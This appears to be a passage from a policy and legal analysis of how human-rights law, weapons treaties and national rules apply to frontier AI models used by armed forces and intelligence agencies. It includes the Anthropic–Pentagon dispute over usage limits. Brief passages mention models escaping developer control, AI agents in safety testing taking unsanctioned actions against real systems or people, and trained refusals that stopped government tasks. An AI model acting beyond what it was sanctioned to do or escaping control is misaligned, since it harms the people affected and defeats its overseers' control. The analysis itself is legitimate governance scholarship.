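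The court agreed that a state must take "appropriate steps to safeguard the lives" of people within its jurisdiction, a principle it later built on in *Öneryıldız*. But it ruled unanimously against her. It could not consider the failure to measure her father's exposure, partly because that failure happened in 1958 and Britain had accepted individual complaints only about events from January 1966 onwards. As for the warning, official measurements suggested that radiation had not reached dangerous levels where ordinary servicemen lived and worked, so officials in the late 1960s could have been reasonably confident that her father was safe. The evidence also did not establish that a father's exposure to radiation causes leukaemia in a child conceived later.

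The judges asked what the government knew at the time. That is a fair way to assess blame, but it favours a government that has measured too little, unless the court can ask why it did not measure more.

Kenneth McGinley, an army engineer, had been about 25 miles from five of the explosions, and Edward Egan had been on a ship about 60 miles from one. They blamed radiation for their health problems and applied for new or larger pensions, but the Ministry of Defence maintained that McGinley's exposure had been zero. In *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom* (1998), decided on the same day as *L.C.B.*, they complained that the government had withheld the relevant records from them.

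The case produced a new duty under Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life. When a government engages in hazardous activities that may have hidden health effects, it must give the people involved "an effective and accessible procedure" for seeking information about those activities. The men still lost, by five votes to four, because they could have asked the pensions tribunal to order disclosure but had not. The European Commission of Human Rights had thought such a request would probably have failed on national security grounds.

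Three of the dissenting judges thought that, besides providing access to records, the government should have examined the men before and after the tests and monitored their health for as long as they served. They quoted a safety note from March 1958 in which officials called the danger "insidious" because the damage might appear only years later.

New evidence has since weakened the factual basis of these rulings. In 2014 scientists at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment re-examined the original measurements from the island. *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests*, by the historians Hill and Hogg (2026), recounts their conclusion that a 1993 summary, on which the government had relied for decades, was "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate". Some readings had been up to seven times the normal level. The public learned of the review only in early 2026.

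The Labour peer Tom Watson, who campaigns for the veterans, reports in *A bomb in the Pacific, a lie in Whitehall* that the Atomic Weapons Establishment stated in a 1997 briefing note for the Strasbourg hearing that one of the tests had caused no fallout on the island. Yet instruments at a naval camp had recorded about three times the normal radiation on the evening of that test. According to Forces News' *Nuclear test veterans*, a minister told Parliament that parts of the defence ministry and government lawyers had known about the 2014 review that year. In a written answer, reproduced in Lewis and Sandher-Jones (2026), *Defence*, she called the review an unfinished draft.

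This does not prove that L.C.B. should have won. Three times the normal radiation on one evening may be harmless, and she would still have needed evidence that her father's exposure could have caused her illness. Hill and Hogg expect causation to remain hard to prove, and Chatham House's *The long ‘fight for justice’ of Britain’s nuclear test veterans* (2025) mentions a Brunel University study that found no increased genetic damage in veterans' children. But the judges relied on official measurements that now look incomplete, and nobody outside the government could have corrected them.

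On 25 November 2026 the prime minister announced an independent panel to establish what happened (Burnham, *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, 2026). The government hopes for an interim report by October 2027, about seventy years after the first test at Christmas Island.

### Gas tests and unexploded shells

In July 1963 Thomas Roche, a British soldier, took part in tests of mustard gas and nerve gas at Porton Down, the government's centre for research on chemical weapons. He later developed serious breathing problems, and in 1987 he began to look for records of the tests.

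At first the ministry would send information only to Roche's doctor. Roche went on hunger strike outside Porton Down in 1989 and lobbied members of parliament. He received his first original records in December 1997, and further documents kept turning up until April 2005.

Six months later, in *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the Strasbourg court unanimously held that Britain had violated Article 8. It found that Roche, who had been asking for years, should not have had to start a lawsuit or a pension appeal to get an answer. Letters to his doctor and a meeting with a minister did not amount to a proper disclosure procedure. The judges also observed that records are more likely to end up scattered when officials have no duty to disclose them. The court awarded Roche €8,000 for his distress.

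He lost another part of the case by nine votes to eight. British law at the time prevented him from suing the ministry for his injuries. The majority held that the ECHR's right of access to a court did not apply, because national law gave him no right to compensation.

*Roche* is the only one of these three British cases that the applicant won, and it concerned information rather than safety. Britain also did not claim a pressing reason to keep the records secret, whereas a ministry with a classified AI model certainly would.

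The court has dealt more directly with military safety in cases from Turkey. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), a nine-year-old boy lost a leg in a minefield that soldiers had not fenced off properly. In *Oruk v. Turkey* (2014), six children died when ammunition left over from an army firing range exploded. The court found violations of Article 2 in both cases, so the duty to protect life covers hazards that armed forces create.

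The court has not always taken the opportunity to develop that duty. *Vovk and Bogdanov v. Russia* (2020) concerned people who had been injured as children by munitions. In a separate opinion, reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, judges who agreed with the result found it puzzling that the court had asked whether the state was at fault for failing to keep its weapons secure and then left the question unanswered.

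### General Comment 36

Article 6 of the ICCPR also protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) interprets that article, and two of the comment's paragraphs concern dangerous weapons.

Under paragraph 65, a government that studies, develops or buys weapons must always consider their impact on the right to life. Because this duty covers study and development, it applies before anyone uses the weapon. The committee adds that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless they have established that using them would comply with international law.

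Paragraph 66 prohibits states from developing, producing or testing weapons of mass destruction. It also requires them to take measures to keep these weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to guard against accidental use.

Many frontier models used by security agencies are not weapons, so neither paragraph applies to them as such. Paragraph 65 would cover a system that chose its own targets. It would probably also cover a model built for cyberattacks, since it includes "means or methods of warfare". A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not itself be a biological weapon. But if a government must keep such weapons from terrorists, it is reasonable to conclude that the government must also secure a model that would help terrorists build one.

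General comments are not binding, and governments can reject them, although the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it ascribes "great weight" to the committee's interpretations. The United States maintained in its 1995 *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* that the covenant gives the committee no power to issue binding interpretations. Nuclear-armed governments, including the United States and France, also objected to the passage on nuclear weapons while the committee was drafting General Comment 36.

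The committee's record on nuclear weapons gives little reason to expect states to comply. In 1984 it called for a ban on producing and testing these weapons, in a general comment excerpted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, but all five officially recognised nuclear powers were still testing in the 1990s.

### The argument for a duty to assess and contain

Suppose the defence ministry of a European country trains a model to help protect the population against biological attacks. To predict what an enemy might do, the model has to learn how to make viruses deadlier, and the ministry trains it on laboratory data that no company has. About 300 staff and contractors use it. The government has left the whole programme out of the AI convention. The case for a duty under Article 2 of the ECHR goes like this:

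1. The ECHR applies to the ministry, because it has no exclusion for defence. The Turkish minefield and firing range were military too.
2. Running the model is a dangerous activity. The ministry could object that a model is only information, and harms nobody until someone acts on it. But a state's duty extends to violence by other people. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the court condemned Russia for doing too little about a warning that terrorists planned to attack a school in the Beslan area.
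3. The ministry knows about the risk, or ought to. If its own tests show that the model can guide a beginner through the work, it cannot plead ignorance. If it has not run any tests, *Cannavacciuolo* suggests that assessing the risk was part of its duty.
4. It must therefore regulate the programme and take practical precautions. It could keep the model on computers with no internet connection, restrict who can copy it, log what users ask and plan for a theft.
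5. It must have a way to inform people whose health the programme may have affected. Technicians who tried out the model's suggestions on live viruses would have much the same claim as Roche.
6. If people die, the state must investigate properly and hold those responsible to account.

Each step has support in the court's rulings, although no judge has applied them together to an AI system. The third step is the most open to challenge, because the duty to act under Article 2 normally arises when a risk is "real and immediate", and the ministry could argue that an attack with a virus nobody has made is neither. That argument would be weak if someone had already tried to steal the model, and much stronger if the ministry had tested the model carefully and found little danger.

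If the argument succeeds, the ministry would have to do much of what the AI convention's risk management rules would have required, but with less guidance. Article 2 contains no list of tests or records, and the court lets governments choose among reasonable precautions. The court would be unlikely to order the ministry to delete the model. Officials might not find out whether their precautions were good enough until a court ruled on them, possibly after an outbreak.

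### Who can complain before anyone is hurt?

People who think a policy is dangerous can challenge it in the Strasbourg court only if they are victims of it, which usually means that it affects them personally.

Residents of French Polynesia faced this rule in 1995, when they challenged France's decision to resume nuclear tests in the Pacific. In *Tauira and Others v. France*, the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that a future risk could sometimes make a person a victim, but it required convincing evidence that the harm was likely and would affect the applicants personally. It found their evidence insufficient. People worried about an AI programme would need similar evidence, and the ministry would hold most of it.

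The court has made an exception for climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women, together with four of its members, argued that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The court held that the four women were not victims, because they had not shown that they were exposed intensely enough to its effects or urgently needed individual protection. But it allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf, and the association won.

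An association of people worried about engineered pandemics could argue that they too face a danger that threatens everyone, but the court has since made that argument harder. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it rejected the complaints of the associations and of individuals who lived outside the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as polluted, according to the court's legal summary. Nearly everyone is at risk from a pandemic, so it is difficult for anyone to show that they are at special risk.

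A laboratory technician would have a better chance, because technicians work close to the danger. So would people whose data the ministry used for training, because they could complain about a breach of their privacy. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons can violate the right to privacy even during development. Such a case might expose the programme, but a ruling on privacy would not necessarily make the model safer. An applicant could also point out that the court relaxed the victim requirement for secret surveillance, though the comparison is imperfect because a surveillance law can affect a person's privacy as soon as it exists.

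Another government would not have this problem, because Article 33 of the ECHR lets any party bring a case against another without being a victim. Governments rarely bring such cases against allies, but a country whose neighbour has a careless laboratory might have a strong reason to.

### Secrecy and proof

People cannot challenge a programme they do not know exists. Even if a newspaper revealed the ministry's model, the duty to provide information would have to be weighed against national security, a conflict the Court did not have to resolve in *McGinley and Egan* or *Roche*. A ruling against the ministry for withholding documents might not lead to their release, as the Katyn case showed.

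*Gaskin v. the United Kingdom* (1989) offers a partial answer. A man who had grown up in public care wanted to read his file, and some of the people who had contributed to it objected. The court accepted that parts of the file might stay confidential, but it required an independent authority to make the final decision on access. A reviewer with security clearance could play that role for an AI programme, checking the risk assessment without publishing it.

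The UN Human Rights Committee faced the same tension in October 2018, when it discussed how much states should have to reveal about their criteria for lethal attacks. One member, Mauro Politi, warned that weapons controlled by AI would escape the duty if states had to disclose information only "where possible". The committee decided that states "should, in general, disclose" their criteria, which still allows some secrecy.

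After a disaster, relatives of the dead would also have to connect it to the programme. For the court, it is enough that the state failed to take a reasonable measure with a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm, even if nobody can prove that the measure would have saved someone. But if an attacker had used a stolen copy of the ministry's model, two public models and a textbook, the relatives would first have to show that the stolen copy mattered. The evidence might be in the ministry's access logs, and a government's account of its own records can go uncorrected for decades, as happened with the Christmas Island measurements.

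### People abroad and people in war zones

Under Article 1 of the ECHR, a state owes its duties to people "within their jurisdiction", which normally means people on its territory. If a virus escaped from a laboratory in France and spread to Brazil, victims in Brazil would have difficulty suing France.

*Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) makes their position look especially weak. Six young people in Portugal had sued 33 countries over climate change. The court refused to hold the other 32 responsible for how their emissions affected people in Portugal, because that would have extended those states' duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The same objection would apply to a claim over a pandemic.

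This gap matters less for some disasters than for others. A contagious virus threatens both France and Brazil, so precautions that protect people in France also protect people in Brazil. But a model built to shut down a foreign power grid endangers hardly anyone at home if it works as planned.

A state can still be responsible for deliberate violence abroad. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), the court held Russia responsible for the murder of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko, whom two men poisoned with radioactive polonium in London. The killers had exercised physical power over his life, which brought him within Russia's jurisdiction.

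In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), about the five-day war of August 2008, the court held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people caught in the active fighting, because neither side had firm control in a "context of chaos". The ruling left bombing and shelling during that phase largely outside the ECHR. Critics could fairly object that people lost the treaty's protection when they most needed it.

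In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the court took a different view of a longer war. It found that Russia had planned its years of attacks across Ukraine to gain control, which was the opposite of chaos, and that the people affected were within Russia's jurisdiction. The court also held Russia responsible for the destruction of flight MH17 in 2014, which killed 298 people. The judgment covers events until Russia left the ECHR.

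It is unclear how far this would apply to an AI-run cyberattack on another country's hospitals. A state that attacked as part of a planned campaign could well be responsible for the deaths. A single attack from thousands of miles away looks less like *Ukraine and the Netherlands*, and its victims would have to persuade the court that controlling a hospital's electricity is similar enough to controlling its patients.

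The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view. Its General Comment 36 extends a state's duty to protect life to people abroad when the state's military or other activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Victims of a power cut in another country might meet that test, but the committee could only ask the responsible government to comply.

### Governments outside the ECHR

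The duty is weakest in the United States, where it would matter most. The country does not accept individual complaints under the ICCPR, and when it ratified the covenant it declared that the main articles would not be directly enforceable in American courts.

American law offers little help to soldiers in Roche's position. In 1958, James Stanley, an army sergeant, volunteered for what he thought was a test of clothing that protected against chemical weapons, and the army secretly gave him LSD. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that he could not sue for damages because his injuries were connected with his military service.

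Someone in the United States could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which applies a 1948 declaration to countries that have not joined the American Convention. The Commission can publish findings and recommendations, but the United States does not regard them as binding. China has not ratified the ICCPR, so the Human Rights Committee cannot examine a Chinese programme under that treaty.

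The duty still binds Britain, France and Germany if they buy an American model. If the British defence ministry ran one on its own computers and failed to secure it, the ECHR would apply to the ministry's failure, though not to the American company's decisions about how to train the model.

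## Which other rules govern frontier models used for security?

When an army or intelligence agency uses a frontier model, the most detailed rules are usually its own, and it can change or waive many of them. Treaties forbid biological and chemical weapons, and the law of armed conflict restricts attacks, but no treaty specifically requires a government to test its own frontier models or keep them under control. California's law on catastrophic risk applies to AI companies but not to lawful activity by the US government. Companies can write limits into their contracts, but when Anthropic insisted on two such limits in early 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and excluded it.

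Security agencies keep many of their internal rules secret, so a rule may exist even if there is no public record of it. An agency might have strict instructions for storing a dangerous model, or it might have none.

### US defence and intelligence policy

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out its current AI strategy in a memo on 9 January 2026 (Department of War (2026)). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One project gives such models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

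The memo binds the department's staff but treats caution mainly as an obstacle. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not behave as people intend. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and certification. The public text does not mention biological misuse or models that escape human control, though the memo's classified annex may mention them.

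The main public policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It allows such weapons but requires that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior officials must approve weapons covered by the directive before formal development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that hacks power grids would not need this approval.

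On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The directive's 2023 text therefore describes the rules before that revision, which was due in early September.

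In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the memorandum's stated aim is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI. Outsiders will struggle to tell which description is more accurate, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

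A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not undermine the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision directly addresses one possible catastrophe, but courts have little to enforce because it is a statement of policy.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer than the AI convention to regulating catastrophic risks from frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes duties concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

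The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, including expert-level help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the model's escape from its developer's control.

The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This last duty covers unreleased models, which may fall under the AI convention's research exclusion.

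But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. A company adapting a model for the Pentagon would still have to consider whether the model might escape while the company's own engineers were working on it, but would not have to assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the finished version.

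California could not have gone much further, because US states have little power to regulate the federal government. States can regulate its suppliers, but California gave up some of that power through the contract exception.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It puts similar duties on large developers and requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours. Like California's law, it regulates the companies that build models but not the agencies that buy them.

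Most other jurisdictions have less law they could extend to security uses. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence has published an internal directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dated November 2024. It requires the ministry's staff to assess the risks of AI projects and makes named senior officers responsible. The ministry can enforce the directive against its own staff, but a member of the public cannot take the ministry to court for ignoring a step the directive requires.

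The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Its testing also carries risks. Schwab and colleagues cite its July 2026 disclosure of nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI bind companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so an army could use a model without following them. In a 2021 position paper for the UN, China called for human control of weapons that use AI, but the paper is not binding. The Chinese armed forces publish few of their own rules, so outsiders cannot compare them properly with the American ones.

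### The law of armed conflict

The laws of war require every state, whatever technology it uses, to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. An army that let an AI agent cut off electricity to a city's hospitals could be committing a war crime. But these laws don't cover a virus that leaks from a laboratory in peacetime, and they offer little protection once an AI system has stopped obeying the army that built it.

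Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain and China have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Reviewers assess whether a weapon can be used legally, so they could approve an AI system that is lawful when it works as intended but has a small chance of starting a war by mistake. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence may not be reviewed at all, because its government may not consider it a weapon, even if generals use its summaries to choose targets.

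Reviewing AI is also technically harder than reviewing an artillery shell. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may perform badly in a tropical country, and that operators may not notice. They found no binding standards for how militaries design, validate or deploy AI.

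### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds nearly every country, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Its parties may never develop or keep biological weapons or help anyone else acquire them, and they must prevent people on their territory from making them. A defence ministry that used a frontier model to design a virus as a weapon would break the treaty, even if the programme were secret.

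Defensive research is harder to judge. The treaty permits work on pathogens for protective and other peaceful purposes, which could include training a model to predict biological attacks. But it sets no standard for protecting such a model from theft and provides for no inspections.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills this gap. It requires every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to control related materials. Related materials include technology for designing the weapons if a treaty or a national control list covers it. A government could put the most dangerous biological AI models on its list, but the resolution does not clearly oblige it to.

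The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons in similar terms and has an international inspectorate. Both treaties apply to armed forces and intelligence agencies without a security exclusion. They directly address weapons that can cause mass death, but they regulate the weapons and the people who make them, not the AI models that could help make them.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

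Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2023 they told a group of experts to prepare the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a UN resolution in favour of completing this work, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

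Even a successful negotiation would bind nobody until governments had finished and ratified a treaty. The treaty's reach would also depend on how it defined the weapons it covered. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise proposals that cover only fully autonomous weapons, because most systems now in use would fall outside them. A treaty limited to weapons would not cover a model that helped a spy agency design a cyberattack or one that escaped from a government laboratory.

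In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, and China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control".

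These statements matter because they come from the two countries with the most capable models, and neither is a party to the AI convention. But they create no legal duty, and the word "involved" could cover both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who approves forty targets a minute.

### Safety frameworks and contracts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add. The frameworks cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control, so they address catastrophe more directly than most defence policies do. They began as voluntary promises, but California now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, although a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

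A model sold to a security agency may have weaker safeguards than its commercial version. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the safeguards in the government version only record risk scores and cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see those scores. An agency has good reasons not to let a company read its secret work, but the agency is then left to monitor its own use of the model.

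A contract can replace some of that control with a promise. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how reliable such a promise is.

### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the limits were in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

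That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use in combat without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

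The Pentagon objected partly on principle, because Hegseth did not want a company to have a veto over military decisions that elected leaders and the law permitted. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials phone the company for permission if they needed an exception. The Pentagon also worried that an officer whose base was under attack by hundreds of drones could not wait for the company to answer. Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed.

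On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Formal letters followed in early March. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this the first supply chain risk designation of an American company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

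### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government was also discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with the company, which made the government's fears seem less sincere.

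Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon then reviewed that designation and reaffirmed it in early June.

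On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its opinions.

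The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 statute in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin traced one set of refusals to a public health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation.

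The majority was right that a buyer can worry about software refusing an order even if the supplier means no harm. That is a good reason to buy a different model but a weaker one to call the supplier a security risk, especially since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

For now the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while the California ruling blocks the wider measures. Government lawyers had already told the California court that military contractors could use Claude in their work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

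On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thought it would probably succeed because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

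### How far can a supplier hold a government to limits?

Anthropic kept its two limits in its military terms for as long as the Pentagon accepted them, and no court ordered it to sell without them. This power was real but narrow, because the company had no technical way to enforce the limits. It also had no direct view of what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it might never have known if an officer had broken the limits.

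The Pentagon could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid a limit that every leading developer insisted on. Some employees of OpenAI and Google showed support for this by filing a brief in Anthropic's favour in a personal capacity.

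Refusals trained into a model are stronger than contract terms because they work even when the developer cannot see what the customer is doing. But the D.C. Circuit majority counted them among the reasons for excluding Claude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts will have a reason to train fewer refusals into its models.

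This might make developers more willing to remove safeguards for lawful defensive research, which can require much of the same knowledge as building a biological weapon. It would still be illegal for the Pentagon to build one with a model's help.

Anthropic's two limits are more relevant to the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power than to pandemics, cyberattacks or escaping models. A general who plans a coup needs thousands of people to follow orders, and some may refuse or warn others. With autonomous weapons, a coup would need fewer soldiers, and mass surveillance could find opponents before they organised.

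### Where security use has weaker cover

The table compares the main published rules for each danger. The EU's AI Act applies only in the EU. In countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, the state's duty to protect life also applies to security programmes.

| Risk | Main rules for civilian use | Main rules for security use | Where security use has weaker cover |
|---|---|---|---|
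| Biological misuse | Criminal law; California law; EU AI Act; company safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention; Resolution 1540 | Testing and securing models built for lawful defence |
| Cyberattack | Criminal law; California law; EU AI Act; company safeguards | Law of armed conflict; UN Charter's limits on force; agencies' own approval rules | Operations short of war; theft of attack tools |
| Loss of control | California law, including internal use; EU AI Act, mostly after release | Agencies' own testing rules; Directive 3000.09 for some US weapons | Outside testing, incident reports, and models that are not weapons |
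| AI-assisted seizure of power | Criminal and constitutional law; company terms | Constitutional law; surveillance law; limits on using troops at home; supplier contracts | Outside scrutiny of secret programmes; lawful steps that make a coup easier |

The rules on security use are strongest against deliberate biological attack, because the ban on biological weapons has no exception for governments. They are weaker on accidents and theft. A company in California that discovered the theft of a dangerous biological model's weights might have to report it to the state, but no published international rule would require a defence ministry to report the same theft to anyone outside its government.

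In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England using a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. By most accounts, the tool had leaked from the US National Security Agency, which had built it for spying and had no connection to the attackers. A stolen model that could find new flaws by itself would be far more useful to such attackers than one tool.

The gap is widest for loss of control. California's law and the EU's AI Act both address it by name or description, but both exclude most security uses. Weapons treaties were written for weapons that work as their owners intend. The remaining rules are the agencies' own. They may be better than the public can see, but a board can waive the Pentagon's rules unless they come from a statute.

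Civilian law also does little to prevent a seizure of power. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list it, and ordinary criminal law can be enforced against plotters only if they fail. A company planning a coup would still need an army, however, which a government's security forces already have.

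## How could an AI treaty cover security uses and still protect secrets?

An AI treaty could apply to intelligence agencies and armed forces without making them publish their secrets. It could let governments withhold details from the public where necessary but require them to give access to a security-cleared body outside the agency. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited military depots since 1997, and governments can shield unrelated secrets from them. Under the AI convention, the most practical route is a supplementary protocol, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

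### Why governments want to keep security work out

A safety file on a secret AI system can be as sensitive as the system itself. If an intelligence agency tests how well a model breaks into foreign power grids, the results will list the flaws the model found. A rival that stole the list could repair those flaws and guess what the agency was planning. Each overseer who reads the file adds to the risk of theft, because the rival could bribe or hack them.

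Governments also fear binding themselves while their rivals stay free. If Norway spent three months testing a cyber model before using it, Russia, which has not signed the convention, could use its own at once. Norway would be delayed and get nothing in return. Even if Russia joined, Norway could not easily check its compliance, because a trained model can be stored on a few disks in a basement.

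These are good reasons not to publish test results or give up an ability that rivals will keep, but weaker reasons to avoid duties that serve the state's own interests. Norway gains from protecting its model against theft whatever Russia does, and its officers would want to know if the model sometimes ignored orders. Agencies also share secrets with many people already, and Edward Snowden was a contractor, not an overseer, when he leaked them.

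### Do stricter treaties attract fewer parties?

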